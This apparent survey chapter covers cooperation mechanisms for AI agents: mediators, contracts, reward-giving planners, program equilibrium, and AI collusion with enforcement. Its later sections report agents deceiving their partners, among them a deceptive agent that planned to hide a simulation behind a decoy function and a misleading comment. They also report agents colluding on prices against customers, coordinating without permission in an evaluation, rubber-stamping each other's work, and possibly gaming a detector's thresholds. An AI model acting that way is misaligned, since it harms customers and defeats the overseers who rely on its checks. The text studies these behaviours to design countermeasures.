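Bill can reason the same way. If both promise only 1.1, each wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects, so one may exploit the other, or both may defect. With the original payoffs, this trick gains Rose nothing, because she would have to give Bill more than 1 of her 3 points, leaving her with less than 2. The danger therefore depends on how profitable it is to defect alone.

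If a contract requires Bill's acceptance, Rose has to propose a complete one that covers both agents' payments. Bill can refuse it and play the original game, where each expects 1, so he will accept only a contract that gives him at least 1. Because Rose can keep whatever is left, she does best to make the total as large as possible. The total is highest when both cooperate, so she no longer has a reason to propose a deal in which she defects.

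*Alternate contracts for side payments* compares Jackson and Wilkie's simultaneous promises with a procedure in which two players take turns making offers, and finds that taking turns supports more efficiency of a certain type. If both agents instead had to sign a fixed contract at the same time, both refusing could be an equilibrium, because one signature alone would change nothing.

Conditional promises can also fail to determine what the agents will do. If Bill and Rose each promise to cooperate if the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* warns that such commitments can lead to circular reasoning, a problem that also arises when agents commit themselves through readable source code. A mediator's plan avoids this problem by specifying one outcome for each combination of choices.

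### Who gets the gains

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) uses proposal and acceptance as a general design for learning agents. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract and the others can veto it. If none of them does, the contract transfers rewards during the game according to the agents' actions.

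Their main theorem covers games with many steps in which every agent can see the full state. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's plan remains its best choice at every point in the game, which rules out empty threats. For example, Bill might threaten to veto every contract, but once Rose has made an offer that improves his payoff, carrying out the threat would hurt him.

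This guarantee is stronger than the mediator's, which left mutual defection as an equilibrium. But it covers only the total payoff, not how it is divided. If Rose proposes the contract, she can keep nearly all of the gain from cooperation. For example, she could propose that Bill pay her 0.9 if both cooperate and 2.5 if he alone defects, and that she pay him 1.5 if she alone defects.

| What they do | No contract (Rose, Bill) | Equal contract (Rose, Bill) | Rose's contract (Rose, Bill) |
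|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.9, 1.1 |
| Only Bill defects | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Only Rose defects | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is dominant for both agents under Rose's contract. Bill earns 1.1, barely more than he would get from mutual defection, but he is still better off signing. In theory, Rose could reduce his payoff to 1.

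Choosing the proposer at random would make the procedure fairer, though any one contract could still favor some agents over others. Letting several agents propose at once is riskier because the guarantee can then fail, as *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* notes.

The theorem applies to agents that already know how everyone will behave under each contract. Learning agents have to discover this, and early experience can mislead them. An agent might sign a good contract while its partner is still choosing moves at random, get a poor result and learn to reject similar contracts. Haupt and colleagues reduced this problem with a training method inspired by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which prepares an agent for many possible goals. They tested it in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution control and a shared resource.

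They also proved that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward even when agents see only part of what is happening. A larger set contains better contracts, but agents need more time to find them, so a designer has to balance the two. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this search. Its method treats workability as a goal in its own right, and it efficiently found contracts that improved coordination and total rewards in simulated social dilemmas.

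### Payments from an outside planner

A planner outside the game can also change the payoffs, as governments do with taxes and subsidies. In experiments by Baumann and colleagues, a planning agent watched two learners play and then gave each a reward or a fine. The planner tried to raise the learners' total payoff, not counting these rewards and fines.

This makes the planner's own learning difficult. A payment does not directly change the total it cares about, but only how the players learn to behave. Baumann and colleagues therefore had the planner look one learning step ahead. If θ_i is the number that determines player i's probability of cooperating, Δθ_i is the next change in that number and V is the total original payoff, the planner estimates the improvement as

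Δθ_1 × ∂V/∂θ_1 + Δθ_2 × ∂V/∂θ_2

It then adjusts its payments to increase this sum, so it rewards changes in behaviour according to how much they would help the pair.

Baumann and colleagues tested three games. In their prisoner's dilemma, players had reason to defect both out of greed, to exploit a cooperator, and out of fear that the other player would defect. In Chicken, players could still gain by exploiting a cooperator, but cooperating was the better response to a defector. Players in Stag Hunt gained nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so fear was their only reason to defect. Both players started with a 25% probability of cooperating and played 4,000 rounds with the planner on, then another 4,000 with it off.

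| Game | Mutual cooperation without planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation was already an equilibrium there, and the players only needed help to reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner had been changing the payoffs, and the incentive to defect returned as soon as the planner left. Chicken is harder to interpret because the results varied widely between runs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there either, so cooperation would probably have fallen further if the players had continued.

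A designer who wants temporary support to have a lasting effect therefore has to know which game the agents are playing. A short subsidy might persuade companies to adopt a common standard that each will want to keep once the others use it, but it will not keep them from overfishing after it ends.

Permanent intervention can be cheap. The planner started by rewarding cooperation, which was then rare. Once the players mostly cooperated, fining the occasional defector was cheaper, and the amount the planner paid out each round approached zero.

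Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner that could move rewards between players but not add or remove any. Mutual cooperation reached 91% in the prisoner's dilemma but only 69% in Stag Hunt, where results varied greatly between runs. They suggested that Stag Hunt requires making mutual defection less attractive and mutual cooperation more attractive, and that redistribution cannot do this. But a contract can solve their Stag Hunt by redistribution alone. If a lone defector must pay its partner 1.5 of its 2 points, it keeps 0.5 and the partner gets 1.5 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. The weak result probably comes from how this planner learned rather than from a limit on redistribution.

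These experiments date from 2018 and used very simple learners, each with a single adjustable number. In the main tests, the planner could calculate exactly how its payments would affect the learners. When it had to estimate this from samples of play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61%, and its average payments per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, later applied the planner to a game with many steps in which two players collect coins of different colours.

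### What the designs assume

The designs differ in what somebody has to observe, enforce and pay.

| | Mediator | Contract | Outside planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information needed** | who has delegated | what each agent did | what each agent did |
| **Source of enforcement** | control over the delegators' moves | power to collect payments | power to reward and fine |
| **Movement of value** | none | between agents | from the planner or between agents |
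| **Who sets the terms** | whoever designs the plan | the proposer, subject to a veto | the planner |

The mediator needs the least information because it makes the moves itself. Enforcing a contract requires evidence of what other agents did, and the weaker the evidence, the larger the payment must be. If a court can prove only half of all defections, a defector's expected payment is p/2, so p must exceed 2 instead of 1. If it can prove one in ten, p must exceed 10, which is over three times what a lone defector earns. In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) treat creating evidence as part of writing a contract, since whoever offers the contract must be able to prove a breach.

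The paying side often sees only results, which depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent can work at a cost of 1 and succeed 80% of the time, or do nothing and succeed 60% of the time. If the payer offers a bonus for success, working raises the agent's expected income by only a fifth of the bonus, so the bonus has to be at least 5. The payer then spends at least 4 on average to motivate work that costs the agent 1.

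Payers can reduce this expense by sharing what they see. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) studies several payers who each give the same agent a separate task and base their payments on the combined results. With enough identical tasks, the payers can infer fairly accurately from the results what the agent did, so they can get it to choose the best action while keeping almost the entire gain. Better evidence therefore makes cooperation easier to enforce, but it can leave the agent with very little.

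Mediators, contracts and payments all need a trusted enforcer. A corrupt mediator could cooperate on Bill's behalf and defect on Rose's, leaving him with nothing and her with a payoff of 3. Publishing the mediator's plan helps only if agents can check that the mediator follows it. A contract also needs someone to decide whether agents have complied with its terms, which is difficult when they find ways to defect that it does not mention.

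Contracts and planners rely on payments to make up for what agents lose. An agent with no money can sign the 1.5 contract, defect and fail to pay, so the designer may need to collect a deposit of 1.5 from each agent beforehand. Some losses are also hard to compensate. For example, if an agent leaks the medical records of another agent's owner, a payment does not make them private again.

Finally, someone has to choose the terms. Equal shares seem natural when Bill and Rose have identical payoffs, but a large delivery firm and a small one might disagree about whether to split their savings equally or in proportion to their size. Baumann lists differing notions of fairness among the main obstacles to cooperation, because agents that all want a deal can still fail to agree on one. An outside planner can settle the question, but who benefits then depends on the planner's goal. In *Fair Contracts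 in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026), a planner whose only goal was its own profit learned to exploit the agents. A planner whose goal also included fairness learned to offer every agent the same simple contract, which evened out their earnings without lowering overall performance.

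## Agents that can read each other's code

Mediators and contracts commit an agent with help from outside the game. A computer program may be able to commit itself, because its code determines what it will do and another program can read that code before choosing a move. Rose could submit a program that cooperates only with certain kinds of programs, and Bill's program could check this before it acts. The two programs could then cooperate in a single round, without payments.

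Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for this setting in 2004. Two owners each submit a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing a move. The programs are in program equilibrium if neither owner could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Four separate works described this program between 1984 and 2004, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). The program needs its own text for the comparison, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that a programmer can meet this need by writing code that reproduces itself.

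If Bill and Rose both submit this program, each gets 2. If Rose submits anything else, the texts differ and Bill's program defects, so she gets at most 1. The same is true for Bill, so neither gains by changing programs. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Rose could defect while Bill's cooperation stayed fixed. Here she would have to change her code to defect, and that change would make Bill's program defect too. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither reacts to the other's code.

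If Rose's programmer renames a variable, her program works exactly as before, but its text no longer matches Bill's, so both programs defect and each owner gets 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. If a share x of owners use one version and the rest use another, owners of the first earn 1 + x on average and owners of the second earn 2 − x. The more common version therefore spreads, even if the other is just as good. Owners could give their programs a list of acceptable partners, but they would have to agree on the list beforehand.

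### Running the other program first

Instead of comparing texts, a program could run the other one to see what it does, and then do the same. But if both programs work this way, Bill's runs Rose's, which runs Bill's again, and neither ever finishes.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without starting another, and all the earlier runs copy it. At ε = 5%, this takes 20 runs on average.

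The program is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time. That defector earns 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, still well below the 2 it could get by cooperating. Larger groups are harder to handle because each program has to run more of the others. With three players, it runs two others 95% of the time, so each run starts 1.9 new ones on average and the expected number of runs grows exponentially.

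### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues used proofs instead. A proof is a list of steps that follow from one another by fixed rules, so a program can check it. Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

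Two FairBots cooperate with each other, provided they can search through long enough proofs. This result is less obvious, because the first seems to need a proof that the second will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

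This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If you can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then you can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". Anyone who reads the code can prove that if this statement had a proof, both FairBots would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

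The theorem can look like a trick, but the argument behind it has only four steps:

1. Write a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for writing sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the programs can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S gives them a proof that both cooperate.
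3. FairBots that find such a proof cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what S means, so steps 2 and 3 have proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The same argument doesn't show that they defect, because a FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, and finding a proof of defection has no effect on what it does. FairBot's rule therefore leads them to cooperate, whereas a pair of conditional promises would leave the outcome open.

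Renaming a variable makes no difference, because the argument depends on what the programs do. Barasz and colleagues showed that FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or somewhat different rules of proof.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues preferred a program called PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore exploits unconditional cooperators. Critch and colleagues suggest that this could protect cooperation in the long run, because defectors depend on exploiting unconditional cooperators.

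Barasz and colleagues proved that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot if the programs can search through proofs of any length. Real programs must limit their search. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) constructs a PrudentBot with such a limit and checks its results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Whether two of these PrudentBots cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

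### Suspicious designs that cooperate and generous ones that defect

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions whose procedures are open to inspection may behave like such programs. They studied several rules, with surprising results:

| Rule | Meets a copy of itself | Meets a constant cooperator | Meets a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect unless you can prove the other will cooperate | both cooperate | both cooperate | both defect |
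| Cooperate unless you can prove the other will defect | both defect | both cooperate | both defect |
| Cooperate if you can prove that your cooperation implies the other's | both cooperate | both cooperate | both defect |

The first rule is FairBot's. Two programs that follow the second rule defect against each other, even though it seems friendlier because it gives the other program the benefit of the doubt. A proof of defection would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The third rule leads to cooperation, although it seems to leave each program waiting for the other.

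All these results hold only if the search covers long enough proofs. A program that follows the second rule but only checks proofs of up to ten characters cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that the suspicious program defects against the generous one, which cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for their system of proof rules. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while the generous program cooperates. With the payoffs from the caps, the suspicious program gets 3 and the generous program gets nothing.

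They also found a mistake in one of the earlier examples, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Critch and colleagues had written that this program cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but with a long enough search it defects against everyone. If it found its proof, it would defect, so the condition "if I cooperate" would be false. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so finding the proof would make the proved statement true. Specialists misjudged a program a few lines long, so an owner should not rely on intuition to predict how two programs will interact.

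As an institutional example, Critch and colleagues imagine two companies that inspect each other's policies, staff and culture, then sign a statement that both will cooperate. The statement is not a contract and carries no penalty. It works because each company already has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. But two companies that cooperate only because they know little about each other might start defecting once they can inspect each other. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt something like the first pair's policy before they reveal how they work.

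This is an analogy, since nobody can prove from a company's culture what it will do. Critch and colleagues partly address this problem with programs that act at random. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates at least that often, both cooperate in at least 2q − 1 of encounters, or 80% at q = 0.9. But each program must still prove the other's probability of cooperating with certainty, which would be just as hard to do for a company.

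### Language models that write the programs

Language models can now write and read such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code.

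Agents running on Kimi-K2 then wrote programs for two games, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The agents played ten matches, and after each one they saw each other's code and wrote new programs. During a match, each program could also read its opponent's code.

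Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three instructions. Payoff maximisers had to get the highest score they could. Cooperative agents had the same goal but were told to avoid deceiving or harming the other player. Deceptive agents were free to mislead the other player, including through the appearance of their code.

The researchers put each type's average payoffs into the replicator equation, in which types with above-average payoffs become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every mixed starting population, even though agents could read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types could each form a stable population. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is effective there and easy to write, while the Coin Game requires planning movements.

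These results provide little evidence about cooperation in a single encounter. The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first match, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple programs that responded to past moves. Repetition may therefore explain most of the cooperation. The selection analysis also rests on only one model and ten runs per pairing.

Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other agents did, but they did not score much higher than those opponents. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent's program followed a fixed rule, which made every move predictable. It planned to write a program that would simulate the opponent's reply to each possible move and choose the best move. It also planned to hide the simulation behind a decoy function and a comment describing the code as a slightly improved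 simple rule. The finished program included the simulation but not the decoy or the comment, so a careful reader could still have seen what it did. The episode also shows a drawback of transparency, since the opponent's readable code made it predictable.

In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that cooperated with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. Pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves over twenty rounds. This is encouraging, because programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would have defected throughout. However, the prompt encouraged the programs to start by cooperating, and the test included no defecting program that imitated the style of a cooperative one.

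Agents could also publish their strategies in ordinary language. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests this with a game in which one player either shares a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. A language model makes the choice by applying that player's written strategy to the other player's. Of the nine strategies tested, the top three shared only under certain conditions, and they did better than "always share" and "always take". When three models each made the same 81 decisions, every pair of models agreed on at least 93.8% of them. Rewording a strategy is less likely to break cooperation here than with programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, but a model can misread the strategy. The experiment avoids the problem of players lying about their strategies, because the model applies whatever strategy a player has published.

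### When the code on display is not the whole agent

An LLM agent's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which nobody can yet read as a set of rules. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their short programs and such models. An owner could have the model write a short program that makes the decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. But if that program calls a language model to make the decision, reading the program reveals little about what the agent will do.

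Programs may need only partial information about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs that received only a hint about which of the others they faced. When programs needed to be 80% confident before they cooperated, the population always defected if hints removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and always cooperated at 48%. Programs that needed certainty required full transparency. The exact thresholds apply only to this small collection, but they suggest that a little more information can sometimes switch a population from defection to cooperation.

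Each player must also see the program that the other actually runs. Suppose Rose shows Bill an exact-copy program but runs one that defects. If Bill's program cooperates, she gets 3 and he gets 0. Expecting this, Bill has no reason to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither randomises are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

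Imperfect inspection can still prevent this. If Bill detects a substitution with probability d and defects when he does, Rose expects 3(1 − d) + d = 3 − 2d from cheating. This is less than the 2 she gets from honest cooperation if d is above one half. Testing the agent's behaviour is one way to detect substitutions, but it fails if the agent can tell a test from a real encounter and behaves well only in the test.

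An inspection is also worthless if the owner can replace the agent afterwards. Bill and Rose could prevent this by giving both programs to a third party that locks the code, lets each program read the other and then runs them. They would have to trust the third party to run the locked code, much as they would have to trust a mediator to follow its published plan.

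## Collusion and enforcement by an outside authority

Mechanisms that sustain useful cooperation can also sustain a cartel, so an outside authority needs a way to tell the two apart.

### Defining collusion by its effect on outsiders

Collusion has no universal definition, but Hammond and colleagues note that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Secrecy is a poor test for AI agents, because they can learn to keep prices high without hiding or agreeing on anything. The test in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) is instead whether agents' actions harm other agents or outsiders. Someone outside the group, such as a platform operator, decides what counts as harm.

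*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) measures harm against the Nash equilibrium of a single round, which in a market is the competitive outcome. It defines sellers as colluding if they earn more than they would in that equilibrium, customers are worse off, and the sellers keep prices up by punishing any seller that deviates.

Collusion can also happen outside markets. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that coordinated without permission during a 2026 security evaluation that called for independent work.

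### How two sellers keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell the same product to two customers a day. If both shops make a profit of 2 per sale, each serves one customer and earns 2. If one shop cuts its price so that it makes 1.5 per sale, it gets both customers and earns 3, while the other earns nothing. If both undercut, profit per sale falls to 1 and each shop earns 1.

These payoffs are the same as in the game with the caps, so permanent retaliation again sustains cooperation if the continuation probability δ is at least 1/2. But the customers now pay 2 more per day in total, which is what the shops gain.

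The shops also have to notice each other's price cuts. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, analyse a market in which a seller notices a cut with probability ρ, after which both sellers charge the competitive price for good. In the example, undercutting gains a shop 1 today. If the other shop notices, the first loses 1 in every later round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ). High prices therefore last if

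ρδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or equivalently δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ)

| Chance of noticing a price cut | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

The same calculation applies to Bill and Rose, so a public record of everyone's behaviour makes both useful cooperation and cartels easier to sustain.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with sellers running on a DeepSeek reasoning model. Two sellers that valued future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. The difference fell to 7% when only one of them could see the other's past prices, and to 10% when one seller cared only about current profits.

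Three sellers charged more than two did, but prices fell to 11% above the two-seller competitive level with four sellers and to 3% above it with five. Keppo and colleagues ran each version only ten times, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Anthropic's pricing game

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game in which three to eight agents each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent said that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

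Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents, but they could still see a public board of listings and used it to match one another's prices to the penny. Competition law often distinguishes explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may not hold for AI agents. A price on a public board, for example, can be both an offer to customers and a message to rivals.

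The agreed price floors are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs could also reach the same price by competing. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how far the matched prices were above the competitive level, which Anthropic does not report. It also does not say which models played or how many runs there were.

### Checking whether anyone enforces the cartel

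A price well above the competitive level does not show why sellers keep it there. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, investigate the reason by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81, one seller in the copy must charge 1.63. If the other seller then cuts its own price enough to make the first cut unprofitable, the threat of retaliation is holding prices up.

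Tran and Yu trained a small Qwen model to set prices. Copies trained against a rival that matched their last price learned to keep prices high, but they did not react when another seller undercut them. Copies trained against a rival that cheated learned to match its price cuts. When copies of the same type played each other, either type could earn nearly the full profits of a cartel. Only the copies trained against a cheating rival punished cheating, and they did so in just four of nine training runs.

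Customers pay the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A new seller could undercut sellers of the first type without starting a price war. It would have to expect sellers of the second type to match its price cuts, so an authority might need to remove the threat of retaliation or fine the sellers.

### A market that firms can divide

When peers have to punish defectors, each can leave the punishing to others. An outside authority avoids this problem by monitoring the agents and imposing the penalties itself. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested such an authority in a repeated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

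In an experiment whose design follows Lin and colleagues (2024), language models ran two firms that each made products A and B for many rounds. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than the other firm could. The models could see past prices, quantities and profits but could not talk to each other. They quickly divided the market, with each firm taking over the product it made more cheaply.

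The numbers from the earlier experiment show why this is tempting. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total output. Suppose firm 1 can make A for 40 per unit and B for 50, while firm 2 can make A for 50 and B for 40.

| What the firms do | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes 60 units of its cheaper product only | 1,800 | 1,800 | 70 | 70 |
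| Firm 1 also makes 20 units of B | 2,000 | 1,200 | 70 | 60 |
| Competitive equilibrium | 1,444 | 1,444 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Dividing the market is a form of cooperation, because each firm gives up 200 by staying out of the other's product. It raises their combined profit by 711 per round compared with competition. Customers lose 889, measured by the gap between what they are willing to pay and what they pay. Their loss is larger than the firms' gain because some customers stop buying.

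### From evidence to penalty

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published the authority's rules as a governance graph, a map of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", then "fined", then "suspended". It can return to "active" by behaving well or, in some states, by waiting.

Two programs run the system. The Oracle turns market data into cases. It is an ordinary program, not a language model, and it looks for four signs:

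- both firms change their output in the same direction at once
- their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominates a product
- a firm concentrates on one product

When these signs cross fixed limits, the Oracle opens a case. The published rules determine the response. The Controller checks that the graph allows it, applies it and records it in a permanent log, but cannot impose a penalty that is not in the rules. Outsiders can use a digital fingerprint of the rules to check which version was in force.

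Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Two rounds of good behaviour earn a credit that a firm can use to reduce its fine. Each firm also receives a notice every round with both firms' status and advice on how to recover.

The penalties deter collusion if

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

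where p is the chance that evidence leads to a penalty and S is the expected loss from that penalty. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round. If a firm risks one fine per round, a 35% fine takes 630 of its 1,800, so the chance of a fine has to be at least 56%. A 100% fine needs a chance of only 20%.

### Ninety runs under each regime

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives, no governance and a written prohibition. The prohibition was a fixed text in each agent's prompt that banned collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices, and warned that someone might be monitoring the agents' decisions. The researchers ran each regime 90 times, using both mixed pairs of agents and pairs with the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash).

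They compared each run with the competitive equilibrium and scored it from 0 to 4, depending on how much more specialised the firms were and how much more concentrated each product was. The complete division in the example would score 4, or "severe".

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
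| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier for all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect. With the prohibition, the average tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4 for pairs of Grok agents but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

The threat alone did not stop the agents. The Controller issued 427 fines, almost five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Even then, no run reached tier 0, the competitive level.

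The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Agents under enforcement received regular feedback and were told to diversify, while those under the prohibition saw the same text every round. A third group that received the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

### Staying below the thresholds

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy the detector's fixed thresholds without competing. They recommend testing for this, and for cycles in which a firm can break the rules repeatedly at no net loss.

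The published limits leave some room for collusion. A firm can qualify for relief from penalties only if market concentration is at most 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 means two firms share a product equally and 1 means one firm has all of it. A firm with 77% of a product would meet this limit, although its share in the example's competitive equilibrium is only 64%, so the separate check for specialisation would have to detect the collusion.

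Firms could also collude without the collusion tier detecting it. Suppose both firms in the example start from the competitive equilibrium and make 25% less of each product. Prices rise from 63.3 to 72.5, higher than if they had divided the market, and each firm's profit rises from 1,444 to 1,588. But their market shares and specialisation do not change, so the run would score 0. The Oracle might detect the collusion if both firms cut output sharply in the same round, but not if they took turns making smaller cuts.

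This matters for the main result because the Oracle and the collusion tier rely on similar measures. Lower tiers show that the firms divided the market less, but not necessarily that customers paid less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no consumer prices. The 16% fall in total profits is encouraging, but the fines may account for part of it.

The experiment does not show that agents exploited these gaps, but they had little opportunity to learn how. Training could give them that opportunity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using the authority's penalties as a training signal, which might teach a model to compete but might also teach it where the limits are. An authority could make the limits harder to learn by varying them or auditing at random, but firms would then find it harder to check that the authority was treating them fairly.

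### Ending collusion that has already formed

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested fines without notices, so the agents could see them only as lower profits. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices under a prompt that encouraged them to protect their profits. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, their prices averaged 0.57. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.24, and the fines lowered it to 0.08. The fines grew with the amount and duration of overcharging, so they targeted prices directly.

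Adding a third seller that chose random prices near the competitive level worked even better, and pushed the other two sellers' prices below the competitive price for a three-seller market. But Garra used one model and only seven runs per condition, and an authority may not be able to add a seller to a real market.

Fines worked less well against a different kind of collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's programming work. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after seeing the complete record of how it was done, but the channel between them was too small to send that record, so honest agents had to reject everything. Accepting usually earned 10 points, and the agents learned to accept work without checking it properly, which harmed whoever relied on the checks.

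After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono changed the conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents still accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same fine, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
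| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fine may have been too small, since it only cancelled the usual reward for accepting. But most pairs kept accepting even with nothing left to gain, so a larger fine might not have been enough either. The agents seem to have concluded from experience that a summary was good enough evidence.

Replacing one agent did not reliably end the collusion. While the rewards continued, collusion returned within five rounds in half the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all the DeepSeek runs. Repairing the channel did work, and when it could carry complete records, the agents rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono planted.

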